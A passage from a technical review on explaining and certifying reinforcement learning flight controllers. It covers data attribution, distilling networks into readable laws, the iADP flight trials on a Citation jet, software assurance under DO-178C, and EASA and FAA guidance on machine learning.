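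The equations of IDHP suggest a way to fill this gap. The actor's update contains the reward slope plus the discounted output of the critic, and both are sums over the parts of the reward. With one critic for roll rate and another for sideslip, every change in a weight would split into a share for each goal. After the aileron fault, these shares would show whether the rudder's weights had moved to help the aircraft roll or to reduce sideslip. This remains a proposal. It assumes both critics are accurate, and an error in the incremental model would make both shares wrong.

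### Tracing the law back to experience

Data attribution estimates how much each recorded experience contributed to what a network learned. It was developed for networks that learn from a fixed set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the policy collects its own data, so an experience that changes the policy also changes which experiences it collects next.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid this complication by looking at one round of training at a time. They studied proximal policy optimization (PPO), which collects a batch of experiences with the current policy, trains on the batch, and then collects a new one. Each record contains a state, an action, a reward and an advantage estimate, which is the critic's judgement of how much better the action was than the policy's average. The influence of record i is

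Iᵢ = Σ ∇f · ∇L(zᵢ)

Here f is whatever the engineer wants to explain, such as the probability of a certain action, and L(zᵢ) is the training objective for that record. ∇ is the list of slopes with respect to all the weights, and the sum runs over the training steps that used the record. If the slopes of f for two weights are (1, −2) and a record pushes the weights in the direction (0.5, −0.5), its influence is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so it made the action more likely. A record that pushes in the direction (1, 1) has an influence of −1.

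To find out which records harm learning, Hu and colleagues chose an f that stands in for the total return. The most harmful records had inaccurate advantage estimates. In a small grid game, they calculated better estimates by continuing the game many times from the same state and action. These showed that the critic's estimates had the wrong sign in many of the harmful records, positive for bad moves and negative for good ones.

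They also traced how a simulated car learned to slow down behind another vehicle. Early in training, the most influential records were ones in which slowing down had a positive advantage estimate or another action had a negative one, almost regardless of the traffic. Later, they were records of similar situations, with the car close behind another. Near the end, the influences were mostly noise. This kind of evidence is interesting for a certifier because a controller that slows down for the right reason should have learned to do so from the right situations.

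Training without the records scored as harmful matched ordinary training in 20 to 67% fewer rounds, depending on the task. Removing records at random gave worse results than ordinary training. So the scores contain information about which records are harmful, at least on average. But Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a score has no clear counterfactual meaning, so an engineer can't use it to determine what the final policy would have been without the record.

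*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question directly. It defines a record's influence as the change in the result if training had skipped that record and then continued, with all later data changing accordingly. Retraining once per record would take far too long, so the method approximates the influence by calculating the small change in the weights from leaving the record out and following it through every later update. At each update, one term accounts for how the changed weights alter the training step, and another for how the changed policy alters the data it collects.

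In a simulated moon landing, Liu and colleagues found that some experiences looked harmful within their own round but helped in the long run. Judging experiences only within their own round also tended to overrate those from late in a landing attempt.

To test the estimates, Liu and colleagues removed groups of records, retrained over two rounds, and compared the actual effects with the predicted ones. The rank correlation was 0.19 for a simulated four-legged robot and 0.22 for a running one. A perfect ranking would score 1, and guessing would score about 0. A method that ignores later updates scored 0.06 and 0.14. Leaving out the term for changed data made almost no difference, although they warn that this may not hold for other tasks.

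A correlation of 0.2 is enough to help clean data. Filtering with these scores matched ordinary training with an average of 42.8% less experience over six tasks, because a small advantage adds up over thousands of records. But the correlation is far too weak to support a statement such as "the controller has this gain because of the turn at 40 seconds".

Flight controllers like IDHP would be even harder to explain this way. In PPO, an engineer can treat the advantage estimates as fixed while the policy trains on a batch. Hu and colleagues can therefore show that a wrong estimate pushed the policy in the wrong direction, but not which earlier experiences caused the critic's error. In IDHP, the actor, critic and model all learn from every measurement, and the actor then moves the elevator, which affects the next measurement. To trace one measurement's influence as Liu and colleagues do, an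 engineer would have to track small changes in all 218 numbers and in the aircraft's motion. Even a perfect influence score would identify only which measurement mattered, not how it changed the controller. After the aileron fault, the score would presumably point to the seconds just after the 67th, which engineers would already know were important, without showing whether the shared neurons, the model or the critic had carried the change to the rudder.

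For a controller as small as the Citation's, it may be simpler to skip the approximation. An engineer could switch off learning for one second of the simulated flight, let it resume, and compare the final gains with the original ones. Doing this for every second takes 270 reruns, or about 20 hours if the simulator runs no faster than real time. Switching off learning in only one part of the controller would also help separate the routes. The results could be misleading, because if two similar turns teach the same thing, leaving out either one changes little, but leaving out both might change the law. This method wouldn't work for a real flight, because nobody can repeat it with the same gusts.

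## Can a readable controller do the same job?

If nobody can explain a network well enough, engineers can use a different controller. They can copy the trained network into a form people can read and then discard the network, or build a learning controller whose parameters have a meaning from the start. Researchers have tried both approaches for aircraft, and a controller of the second kind has flown on a real Citation jet.

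### Flying the extracted laws

Van Zijl tried the simplest kind of copy, using the linear laws from the SHAP analysis. There was one law each for the elevator, the ailerons and the rudder, with 16 coefficients in all. Earlier checks had only compared the laws' commands with recorded ones. In a further test, the three laws controlled the simulated Citation through the same 270-second flight with their coefficients fixed, so every error affected what the aircraft did next.

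The aircraft remained stable. The ailerons moved almost exactly as they had under IDHP, and the roll rate closely followed its command. Sideslip grew slightly but stayed within 0.2 degrees. Pitch control was clearly worse, because the pitch rate stayed offset from its command, which it had not done under IDHP. Van Zijl concludes that accurate pitch control requires adaptation and suggests that changes in airspeed may be the reason, but did not test that explanation.

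A simpler reason may be that the linear law has no term for accumulated error. If we ignore angle of attack and pitch angle, and assume that holding a steady pitch rate takes −0.5 degrees of elevator per degree per second, the linear law supplies only −0.408. It can make up the difference only through its error term, 0.746(q − c), so the pitch rate settles short of the command by about 0.12 degrees per second for every degree per second it reaches. IDHP can remove this offset by changing its weights, but a PID controller can remove it with fixed gains. Testing the linear law with an accumulated-error term would show whether learning was needed for this flight.

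The test also used the same flight that the coefficients came from, so it doesn't show how the laws would perform in a gust or after a fault. After the aileron failure described earlier, the fixed law would still give the same command for a given roll-rate error, but the aircraft would receive only a quarter of it.

### How distillation works

Van Zijl's laws were a by-product of an explanation. Distillation skips the explanation and trains a simple policy, the student, to imitate the network, which acts as the teacher. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, produced about 40,000 students this way for simple control tasks, simulated robots and Atari games. The procedure is as follows:

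1. Choose a form for the student, such as a linear law or a decision tree with a limited number of nodes.
2. Let the teacher control the machine, and record each state along with the teacher's action.
3. Fit the student to these records, treating the teacher's actions as the right answers.
4. Let the student control the machine. Record the states it reaches, and label each one with the action the teacher would have taken there.
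5. Add the new records to the old ones and fit a new student to all of them.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 a set number of times and keep the last student.

Stopping after step 3 is called behaviour cloning, and the full procedure is called DAgger. The extra steps matter because a student's small errors lead it into states the teacher never visited, where behaviour cloning gives it no guidance. Kohler and colleagues found that DAgger produced better students on both the control tasks and the robots.

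A third version, Q-DAgger, gives each record a weight:

w(s) = V(s) − min over u of Q(s, u)

The weight is the gap between the teacher's value for the state and its value for the worst action there. If the state is worth 10 and the worst action 9.5, a mistake hardly matters and the weight is 0.5. If the worst action is worth −40, the weight is 50. A small student can't match the teacher everywhere, so the weights make it match where mistakes matter most. Q-DAgger needs a teacher that estimates the value of each action in a list, so it doesn't directly suit an elevator that can take any angle.

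Kohler and colleagues print one linear student in full. The task is Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley until it can climb the right-hand slope. With position s (from −1.2 to 0.6) and velocity v (at most 0.07 in either direction), the student calculates three scores and takes the action with the highest:

push left: 0.969s − 30.830v + 0.575

coast: −0.205s + 22.592v − 0.63

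push right: −0.763s + 8.237v + 0.054

A reader can work out the strategy by hand. Near the bottom of the valley, at s = −0.5, the engine pushes left if the car is rolling left faster than about 0.009. Otherwise it pushes right, or coasts if the car is close to top speed. So the engine mostly pushes in the direction of travel, which builds momentum. Higher up, at s = 0.3, the engine pushes left unless the car is climbing faster than about 0.027. This turns the car back from climbs that are probably too slow to succeed. Finding this strategy in a large network would take many experiments.

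### Thirteen terms for a pendulum

A student can also be a formula with powers and products. Bakker and Mohammad (2025), in *Towards Sparse Hardware-Efficient Control of the DelFly*, wanted such a formula for a flapping-wing drone too light to carry the computer a large network needs. They used Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics (SINDy), a method designed to discover equations of motion from data. SINDy starts with a library of candidate terms and finds the coefficients that best reproduce the teacher's actions. It then deletes every term whose coefficient is below a threshold, refits the rest, and repeats until the set of terms stops changing.

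They tested the method on a simulated pendulum that has to swing up and balance. The shortest polynomial law for the torque was

T = 0.119 − 0.995y − 1.204ω − 2.702xy − 2.980xω + 0.650x²y − 1.381x²ω + 0.134y²ω − 0.315ω³ + 0.472x³y − 0.219x³ω + 0.255xy³ − 0.086xω³

Here x and y are the cosine and sine of the pendulum's angle from vertical, and ω is its angular velocity. The formula is much shorter than a network but harder to read than four gains, since ω alone appears in seven terms. The variables also seem to have been rescaled, because the thesis's plot of the cosine reaches −3, and a cosine can't go below −1. A reader would need the scaling factors too.

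For use on a small chip, Bakker and Mohammad rounded each coefficient to a sum or difference of at most two powers of two, so that the chip can shift digits instead of multiplying. For example, −2.702 became −2.5. They also tried a library of terms that suit the chip's circuits. The table shows the mean squared error in copying the teacher's actions after rounding, and the average reward over ten runs, where closer to zero is better:

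| Controller | Terms | Copying error | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher network | – | – | −169 |
| Polynomial law | 13 | 0.25 | −212 |
| Polynomial law | 56 | 0.69 | −182 |
| Chip-friendly law | 7 | 0.36 | −1,072 |
| Chip-friendly law | 109 | 0.20 | −1,118 |

Among the copied laws, the one with the smallest copying error performed worst and the one with the largest error performed best. Average error over recorded states is therefore a poor guide to how well a copy will control a machine. Performance seems to depend on where the errors fall and whether feedback corrects them or makes them grow.

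The smaller differences in the table mean little. The teacher averaged −119 in an earlier set of ten runs, so its two scores differ by more than its score in the table differs from the 13-term law's. The thesis's appendix also prints the same 13-term equation for all eight variants of the pendulum law, including one that should have 109 terms, so some results may have been mixed up. But the gap between the two libraries is far too large to be noise. The chip-friendly terms apparently could not express what the task required, however many the law contained.

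Bakker and Mohammad did not obtain a formula for the DelFly itself. When they trained agents in a simulation of the drone, the rewards looked like noise and none of the algorithms learned to fly it. They suspect a fault in their mathematical model. Distillation can't help in such a case because there is no good teacher to copy.

### Trees with a control law in each leaf

A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to the state until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. In *SPLIT-PO* (Hellouin de Menibus, 2025), each leaf holds a linear control law. This closely resembles gain scheduling, except that the learning algorithm chooses both the gains and the borders between flight conditions. The tree learns directly from rewards, without a teacher, while adjustable gates and a penalty on complexity remove branches that contribute little.

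On a simulated moon landing, the tree's average reward was 285, against 287 for a neural network. Across the benchmarks, the trees had 100 to 1,000 times fewer parameters than the networks, and some had only one to three leaves. A tree with one leaf is a linear control law, so some of these tasks may not have needed a network. The trees needed more experience to train than the networks did. Hellouin de Menibus also proves that such trees can approximate any function, but the proof allows as many leaves as necessary, so it doesn't show that three are enough to control an aircraft.

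Two neighbouring leaves of a tree can give different elevator angles at their common border, so a tiny change in the aircraft's state could make the elevator jump. This matters more in an aircraft than in a benchmark. Designers of gain schedules can avoid such jumps by interpolating between sets of gains, and a tree would need something similar.

### Measuring readability without readers

All of this assumes that one can tell which policy is more readable. Studies with human readers are expensive, so Kohler and colleagues estimate the effort of working out one action by hand from the time a computer needs to calculate it, and the effort of reading the whole policy from the program's size in bytes. Before measuring, they rewrite every policy in Python as a sequence of plain arithmetic operations. Without this step, policies of the same type scored almost the same regardless of how many parameters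 they had.

The two measures can give different results. A large tree takes a long time to read but is quick to use, because each decision follows only one path. Trees were more readable than neural networks when judged by calculation time, but networks could be more readable than trees with a similar number of parameters when judged by size.

Whether more readable policies got less reward depended on the task. In the moon landing task, policies could become much simpler without losing reward, and the best compromise was a small neural network. In the video game Pong, the best compromise was a tree, and the least readable policies failed to solve the game, perhaps because simplicity prevents overfitting. In Seaquest, a game whose state has 180 variables, no student reached the target score. The number of state variables was the best predictor of how readable a good policy could be. This is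 encouraging for the Citation's pitch controller, which has only four inputs.

Kohler and colleagues also tested whether readable policies are easier to verify. For each task, they randomly generated 500 pairs of a region of states and a range of actions, and timed how long a solver took to prove that no state in the region leads to an action in the range. The time rose steeply with a policy's complexity. But they compared only linear laws and networks with at most two layers of 16 neurons. They left out trees because trees need different software, so the times would not have been comparable. The result therefore supports keeping networks small, but doesn't show whether a tree is easier to verify than a network.

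Both measures count arithmetic operations, which doesn't show whether a person can understand the controller. The two-neuron controller from an earlier section would score very well because it takes only a few operations, yet it is hard to tell from its weights how it treats large errors.

### A copy certifies only itself

A proof that a readable student is safe would not apply to the network it imitates, so the proof would not justify flying that network. For example, a certifier could prove that the linear formula for the two-neuron controller always responds to a large pitch-rate error, but the network the formula copies would still not respond to one.

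To apply a proof about the copy to the network, engineers would need a limit on how far the two controllers can differ in every state the aircraft might reach. They could only get this limit by analysing the network, which the copy was meant to let them avoid. Hours of successful flight with the network are also not evidence that the copy works, since a copy can resemble a good controller and still fail, as the 109-term pendulum law did.

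These difficulties disappear if the student controls the flight. The network is then only a design tool, and a certifier can judge the linear law or the tree by its own test results, as if an engineer had written it.

### A learner made of matrices

A copied law is normally frozen, but Incremental Approximate Dynamic Programming (iADP) can still learn in flight. It uses matrices instead of actor and critic networks. Konatala, Milz and colleagues chose iADP because they had to verify the controller before it could fly (*Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws*, 2024). They wanted an algorithm that adapts quickly, needs little data, runs on the aircraft's computer, and has few learned parameters, each with an understandable meaning.

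The controller minimizes a cost instead of maximizing a reward. For each time step the cost is

(y − c)ᵀQ(y − c) + uᵀRu

where y is the measured rate, c is the commanded rate and u is the deflection of the control surfaces. The designers choose the matrices Q and R, which set how much tracking errors and large deflections count.

The value function, which here estimates the future cost, has a fixed quadratic form:

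V(z) = zᵀPz

The vector z contains the state and the command. When z has two entries, zᵀPz is P₁₁z₁² + 2P₁₂z₁z₂ + P₂₂z₂². Its graph is a bowl, and the kernel matrix P determines how steep the bowl is in each direction. P must be positive definite, which means the bowl curves upwards everywhere and has a lowest point.

Learning and control then take four steps:

1. Recursive least squares updates the matrices F and G of the incremental model, as in IDHP.
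2. The model predicts the next state, z′ ≈ z + FΔz + GΔu.
3. The controller updates P with the Bellman equation, zᵀP_new z = cost + γz′ᵀP_old z′. Each recorded moment gives one such equation. The entries of P_new appear in it only as multiples of known numbers, so the controller can collect many moments and solve for all the entries by least squares.
4. The controller finds the change in deflection that minimizes the estimated future cost. Because the cost is quadratic, setting its slope to zero gives the answer directly:

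Δu = −(R + γGᵀPG)⁻¹ [R·u_prev + γGᵀP(z + FΔz)]

It adds this change to the current deflection, u_prev. There is no actor to train, no backpropagation and no learning rate. Anyone who has F, G and P can calculate the control law from them.

The machine from the earlier one-weight example, x′ = 0.9x − 0.5u, shows the steps in numbers. Let the command be 0, so that z is just x, and let Q = 1, R = 0.1, γ = 0.8 and P = 2. With no control input, the state has just fallen from 1 to 0.9. The correct model has F = 0.9 and G = −0.5, so without a change in control the next state would be 0.9 + 0.9 × (−0.1) = 0.81. The formula gives

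Δu = −[0.8 × (−0.5) × 2 × 0.81] / [0.1 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 2] = 1.296

and the state drops to 0.81 − 0.648 = 0.162. The cost of this step is 0.9² + 0.1 × 1.296² = 0.978, and the discounted future cost is 0.8 × 2 × 0.162² = 0.042. The new P is their sum divided by 0.9², which is 1.26. Further updates would bring it to about 1.23.

If the model has G = +0.5 instead, the formula gives −1.296 and the state rises to 1.458. The new P is still 1.26, because iADP calculates it from the predicted state, and the faulty model also predicts 0.162. An engineer therefore can't detect the fault from P, but one who knows which way the control works can see that G has the wrong sign. In a network, an engineer couldn't detect this fault from any single number.

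### Twenty-one trials in a Citation

Konatala and colleagues tested iADP in November 2022 and August 2023 on a Citation II research aircraft with an experimental fly-by-wire system. They believe this was the first flight of a reinforcement learning controller that learned online in an aircraft of this class. In each of 21 trials, the controller started with no model of the aircraft and no earlier training. It controlled either pitch or roll, and a computer generated the commands. The tests still relied on some prior knowledge, because the team had tuned Q, R, the discount factor and the forgetting factor on a detailed simulation of the same aircraft.

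The first ten trials used sequential learning. The controller estimated the matrices F and G while the control surfaces made a planned series of movements. It then froze F and G, learned a third matrix, P, and froze that too before the final test. In the first successful pitch trial, the planned movements lasted about 20 seconds, and the controller updated P for only five seconds, using 20 seconds of recorded data. The aircraft then tracked its commanded pitch rate for 40 seconds. The last eleven trials used continuous learning, in which all three matrices kept changing during flight.

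The team marked five trials as failures, all of which used sequential learning. In two pitch trials, entries of G had the wrong sign when the controller froze them. The elevator at first moved the aircraft away from the commanded pitch rate, and the aircraft entered an abnormal flight condition. P was no longer positive definite, so the function the controller was meant to minimize no longer had a minimum.

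The other three failures were in roll. In the two November trials, the planned aileron movements rolled the aircraft unevenly, and it left level flight before the parameters had settled. For the August trial, the team switched to symmetrical movements and shortened the learning phases. The model then predicted the aircraft's motion well, but the controller froze P too early and the aircraft again left level flight.

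All eleven trials with continuous learning succeeded, and the controller could fly the aircraft even when its estimate of G was poor. But these trials came last, after the team had learned from the earlier failures, so the comparison isn't clean. Success was also defined generously, since it included two early pitch trials in which the response oscillated.

The readable parameters helped find the cause of the pitch failures. After the flights, Konatala and colleagues plotted each trial's tracking error against its estimates and found that the large errors went with unusual values of G, including values with a physically impossible sign. Checking the signs before the controller took over could have stopped both trials. The team suggests penalizing wrong signs in the estimator or running it more slowly. It ran 1,000 times a second, and the aircraft moves so little between updates that sensor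 noise can easily hide the real motion. The sensors also had different delays, from under 1 millisecond for the control surfaces to 100 milliseconds for the angle of attack.

A display let the team compare the model's predictions with the measured states during flight. But accurate predictions don't guarantee that G is correct, because an error in F can offset an error in G.

In the last five trials, the controller learned to fly the aircraft in its normal configuration (twice), with the landing gear down, and with the flaps at 15 and 40 degrees. It tracked roll commands in all five, with some oscillation at 40 degrees. P differed most between the normal configuration and fully extended flaps, which makes sense because the flaps change the aerodynamics considerably. The estimates of G varied so much that the team found them hard to compare. G had the clearest physical meaning of the matrices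 but was the least reliable, so an engineer who read its entries as facts about the aircraft would often have been misled.

The trials don't show whether iADP gives up performance for readability, because no network or classical controller flew the same tasks for comparison. The quadratic value function is probably adequate for gentle manoeuvres, in which the Citation behaves almost linearly. Konatala and colleagues say that the controller can't handle large changes in speed or altitude, and that it leaves the aircraft at a slight angle after a manoeuvre because it tracks only rates. They introduced no faults in flight.

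### Where readability costs performance

*Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets* (Gaudet, 2026) directly compares three controllers in simulations of an interceptor missile: a classical autopilot with scheduled gains, the same autopilot with a network that adjusts the gains in flight, and a network that replaces the autopilot entirely. An interception counted as successful if the missile passed within 25 centimetres of the target.

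| Conditions | Scheduled gains | Learned gain adjustment | Fully learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Small disturbances and model errors | 70% | 80% | 95% |
| Larger model errors | 60% | 70% | 84% |
| Target movement absent from training | 58% | 54% | 92% |

Making the controller readable did not reduce performance under ideal conditions. Performance dropped once the target manoeuvred, the sensors distorted its position and the aerodynamics differed from the model. Adjusting the gains usually recovered less than half of the lost performance, and in the last row it lowered performance slightly further.

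Gaudet nevertheless suggests that the middle option could help with certification. Engineers could limit how far the network may shift each gain, so that every permitted combination keeps an adequate stability margin in the standard linear analysis. The certification procedure could then resemble the current one. But Gaudet offers these limits only as a possibility, so it is unknown how much of the improvement would remain with them in place. The linear analysis also wouldn't guarantee stability. Gaudet points out that even the classical autopilot isn't provably stable when the real aerodynamics are nonlinear and uncertain. And a system that is stable with any fixed set of gains can still become unstable if the gains change quickly. Engineers could still read the autopilot's structure, but they would have to interpret the network to learn why it changed a gain.

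Some performance may be lost because the readable form is too simple, and better terms can recover it. Demir, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) show this in *An integrated interpretable control effectiveness learning and nonlinear control allocation methodology*, using a simulated fighter with seven control surfaces. They made a readable model of how the aircraft responds to its control surfaces, not a readable control law. An optimizer uses the model to find deflections that produce the desired motion.

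They built the model with SINDy, but chose candidate terms from the known equations of a rotating aircraft, because general polynomials had not given consistent results. From 100 simulated manoeuvres of ten seconds each, they obtained a model with 38 terms. Over 100 test manoeuvres, the average errors in tracking the commanded rates, in radians per second, were:

| Model used by the controller | Roll | Pitch | Yaw |
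|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.134 | 0.109 | 0.122 |
| Sparse, 38 terms | 0.082 | 0.014 | 0.036 |
| Full nonlinear simulation | 0.040 | 0.006 | 0.019 |

In nearly level flight, all three worked about equally well. In violent manoeuvres, the linear model failed, while the sparse model removed most of the linear model's error in pitch and yaw. Demir and colleagues call the sparse model's accuracy comparable to the full simulation's, although its errors were about twice as large. The sparse model took 0.16 seconds of computing time, about a quarter of the 0.59 seconds the full simulation took with a standard solver.

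Because the coefficients have a physical meaning, Demir and colleagues could compare some of them with values calculated from the aircraft's mass distribution. Most agree to within about 1%. One learned coefficient has the opposite sign to the "known" value in their table, but the table is wrong, because their own equation of motion gives that term a minus sign. A reader can find such a mistake by hand. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the method used the calculated values to build the candidate terms and also constrained the coefficients. Five of the seven are almost exactly 1% too small, possibly because a constraint held them there.

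The model can also adapt. When the rudder jammed in one simulation, the model's predictions became inaccurate, the controller updated the coefficients, and tracking recovered after a short disturbance. But the update rule has no physical constraints, so the new coefficients may fit the damaged aircraft without describing it correctly.

For the Citation, a few fixed gains are probably enough in calm flight, even for pitch if the control law includes accumulated error. A simple law is most likely to do worse than a learning controller during faults and near the stall, which are also the conditions for which engineers want a learning controller. A fair test would compare IDHP in those conditions with a readable law that uses the full range of classical design techniques, including gains scheduled by airspeed, but none of these studies ran one.

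## What do certification rules ask to be known about a learned controller?

Before an aircraft may carry passengers, an aviation authority must certify its design. The authority is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. The manufacturer presents evidence that the design meets published requirements, and the authority judges that evidence. The requirements are stricter for failures with worse consequences. On a large aeroplane, any failure that could destroy the aircraft must have a probability below about one in a billion per flight hour, and no single fault may cause it. These limits apply to a controller with full command of the elevator, because its failure could destroy the aircraft.

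These requirements concern what the aircraft does, not whether anyone can read its control law. But engineers developed the usual methods of meeting them for control laws they had written themselves, and some of these methods reveal very little about a network.

### How engineers clear a control law

Clearance is the work of showing that a control law is safe throughout the flight envelope, the range of conditions in which the aircraft may fly. *Supporting Stability Analysis of Aircraft Flight Control Laws* (Bonalumi, Raciti and Amigoni, 2025) divides this work into stability analysis, assessment of handling qualities (whether the aircraft responds acceptably to the pilot) and simulations with a pilot at the controls. Flight tests then check the predictions on the real aircraft.

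Stability analysis measures how wrong the engineers' model can be before the aircraft becomes unstable. The gain margin is the factor by which the aircraft's response to the controls could grow before that happens. A common minimum is 6 decibels, or a factor of two. The phase margin is how much extra delay there could be before the aircraft becomes unstable, expressed as an angle. A common minimum is 45 degrees.

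The one-state machine from earlier, x′ = 0.9x − 0.5u with u = wx, illustrates both. At the best weight, w = 1.8, the state drops to zero in one step. The machine becomes unstable when w exceeds 3.8, so the gain margin is 3.8 / 1.8 = 2.1, or 6.5 decibels. If the action arrives one step late, the limit falls from 3.8 to 2 and the margin to 1.1, so the law still works but has very little room for error.

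For an aircraft, engineers repeat the margin calculation at thousands of points for each configuration. According to Bonalumi and colleagues, the points differ in Mach number, altitude, airspeed, angle of attack and load factor, and engineers check each one with the expected model and again with deliberate errors in the model. If a margin is too small, they may restrict how the aircraft can fly. The final report divides the flight envelope into regions with similar margins and gives a reasoned judgement on each, so even conventional clearance relies partly on experience.

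The same calculation works for a frozen network, because the margins depend only on its gains at each point. For the Citation's actor, the gains follow from the 50 weights. The analysis could expose a loss of margin at higher speeds. The actor doesn't measure airspeed, so its gains in steady flight hardly change with speed, but the force from the elevator grows with the square of the speed. If nothing else changed, a 6-decibel margin at 60 metres per second would be gone at 85. A gain schedule would avoid this by reducing the gains as the aircraft accelerates.

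However, margins describe only small disturbances around steady flight. In the two-neuron controller, u = tanh(2e + α) − tanh(e − α), the gain for the pitch-rate error e in steady flight, where e is zero, is 1 − tanh²(α). This is positive for every angle of attack, so the analysis would give the correct sign at every point checked, even though the controller's output approaches zero when the error is large. A simulation with a large enough command would reveal this fault. Conventional laws also have nonlinear parts, such as limits on deflection, but their designers put them there and know where to test them.

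### What software assurance checks

Control laws run as software, and a stability margin can't show whether that software contains a programming mistake. Testing alone can't rule mistakes out either, since a billion hours of testing is about 114,000 years. Authorities therefore also examine how the developers made the software. The standard they accept for this is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. Its five levels range from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives and Level D has 26.

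Much of the standard depends on tracing. Developers link each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and each piece of code to a requirement. They derive tests from the requirements, including tests with abnormal inputs, then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests run. At Level C, the tests must run every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision in the program come out both true and false. At Level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. If some code never runs during the tests, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the program contains code that nobody requested.

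For a classical controller, engineers apply these checks to the control law itself. If the elevator must push the nose down when the pitch rate is too high, an engineer can trace that requirement to the line u = k(q − c), see that k is 0.5, and confirm that the sign is right.

The program for the Citation's actor is about as short. The whole calculation from inputs to elevator takes a few lines with two loops, and none of the lines branches on the aircraft's state. One test with any state therefore runs every statement and makes each loop both repeat and end. Apart from the tanh routine, which needs its own tests, that test achieves full coverage even at Level A, and it would do so even if the 50 weights were random.

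A readable controller can need more tests than the network to reach full coverage. If a program has a separate branch for the gains of each of twelve flight conditions, full coverage takes at least twelve tests, because each test runs only one branch. The network's code has no such branches because its behaviour depends on its weights, which coverage doesn't measure.

Tracing has the same problem. Every requirement about the elevator traces to the same few lines and the same 50 weights, and changing one weight can affect all of those requirements at once. Developers could get around this by writing a requirement that the program calculate this formula with these weights. Every line would then trace to a requirement, but the trace would show only that the aircraft carries the trained weights, not that those weights are good.

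Tests derived from requirements are more useful because they compare the elevator's actual movement with the required movement. They can catch a bad network, but only in the situations someone thought to test. Coverage shows when the tests of conventional code have missed something, but it doesn't show this for a network.

### Which new rules cover reinforcement learning?

Authorities and industry have been writing more rules for machine learning, but few were final in early December 2026. The most detailed official text is Issue 2 of EASA's *Concept Paper* (2024). It is guidance, not law, but EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and leaves reinforcement learning for a later issue.

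EASA (2026) released that later version, Proposed Issue 03, in June. It adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which a person may be absent or only remotely present. The consultation ended on 12 August. EASA's paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities still described the document as a proposal (EASA, 2026).

EASA is also preparing binding rules. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the notice covers "data-driven" systems and that EASA planned a second notice for 2026. EASA classifies reinforcement learning as data-driven AI. But the notice appeared seven months before EASA's first guidance on reinforcement learning, so it probably offers little specific help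 with a learned controller.

The industry standard is also late. SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it, under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. The committee's August 2025 slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. A separate report on reinforcement learning and the gaps in the standard is due in mid-2027, so the standard itself probably won't be enough to certify a controller like the Citation's.

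In the United States, the FAA published a *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. It sets out principles and future work, not objectives for an applicant to meet. It mainly distinguishes "learned" AI, which no longer changes, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. The training method doesn't affect this classification, so a frozen reinforcement learning controller counts as learned AI. The roadmap favours starting with low-risk uses and relying on industry standards, so delays to ARP6983 affect the American plan too. In June 2026, the US report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* still described uncertainty about how to certify such technology with confidence.

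### Who must receive an explanation?

Issue 2 defines explainability as the ability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how a system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. What counts as suitable depends on the audience. EASA expects developers, certifiers and investigators to need a very detailed view of the system's inner function, while pilots need information that helps them operate the aircraft. For the Citation's frozen pitch controller, this might mean:

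| Audience | Purpose under Issue 2 | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | find errors and the model's limits | gains in each flight condition, and where the linear formula stops working |
| Certifier | support certification and oversight | the same, with evidence that the gains are accurate |
| Pilot | anticipate and understand the system's actions | a timely warning that the aircraft has left the tested conditions |
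| Investigator | reconstruct an accident or incident | recorded inputs and outputs, and the exact weights |

The controller issues fifty elevator commands a second, too many for a pilot to use an explanation of each, but an investigator could use them all. Issue 2 requires enough recorded data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs. The pitch controller has four inputs and one output, so a ten-hour flight produces nine million numbers, which fit easily on a memory chip. An investigator could recalculate every command from these numbers and the frozen weights, but would still have to work out why training had produced those weights.

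The requirements for developers and certifiers are less specific. An applicant has to list who needs explanations and why, and document methods that meet those needs. The explanations should at least clarify the link between inputs and outputs, help detect remaining bias, and support the claim that the system has no unintended behaviour. The example methods, which EASA calls illustrative, are mostly for networks that process images.

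Issue 2 therefore leaves the choice of method to the applicant and doesn't specify how accurate an explanation must be. An applicant could submit SHAP plots like the ones from the near-stall flights, which looked convincing but implied the wrong control law. A certifier could reject them under the word "reliable" in the definition, but would first have to ask for a further check, such as rebuilding the commands from the explanation.

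The other documents require less, or their requirements aren't settled yet. The part of the AI Act on which EASA's proposed rules are based requires technical documentation for authorities, automatic records, and enough transparency for users to interpret a system's output. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes EASA's version as independent of the technology, so EASA's rules are unlikely to specify what a certifier should know about an actor's gains. EUROCAE presented ED-324 for consultation as a process standard, which suggests that its main evidence will be records of how developers specified, trained and checked a model. EUROCAE may cover explanations for pilots in a separate report on human factors, which is also still a draft. The FAA's roadmap doesn't prescribe an explanation for any of the four audiences.

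### What evidence can replace an explanation?

EASA's main addition is "learning assurance". Since nobody can trace a network's behaviour to lines of code, the applicant has to show that the training data were suitable, the training process was sound, and the trained network works on data not used in training. EASA treats learning assurance as a precondition for explainability, because explaining a model is of little use if nobody has confidence in its performance.

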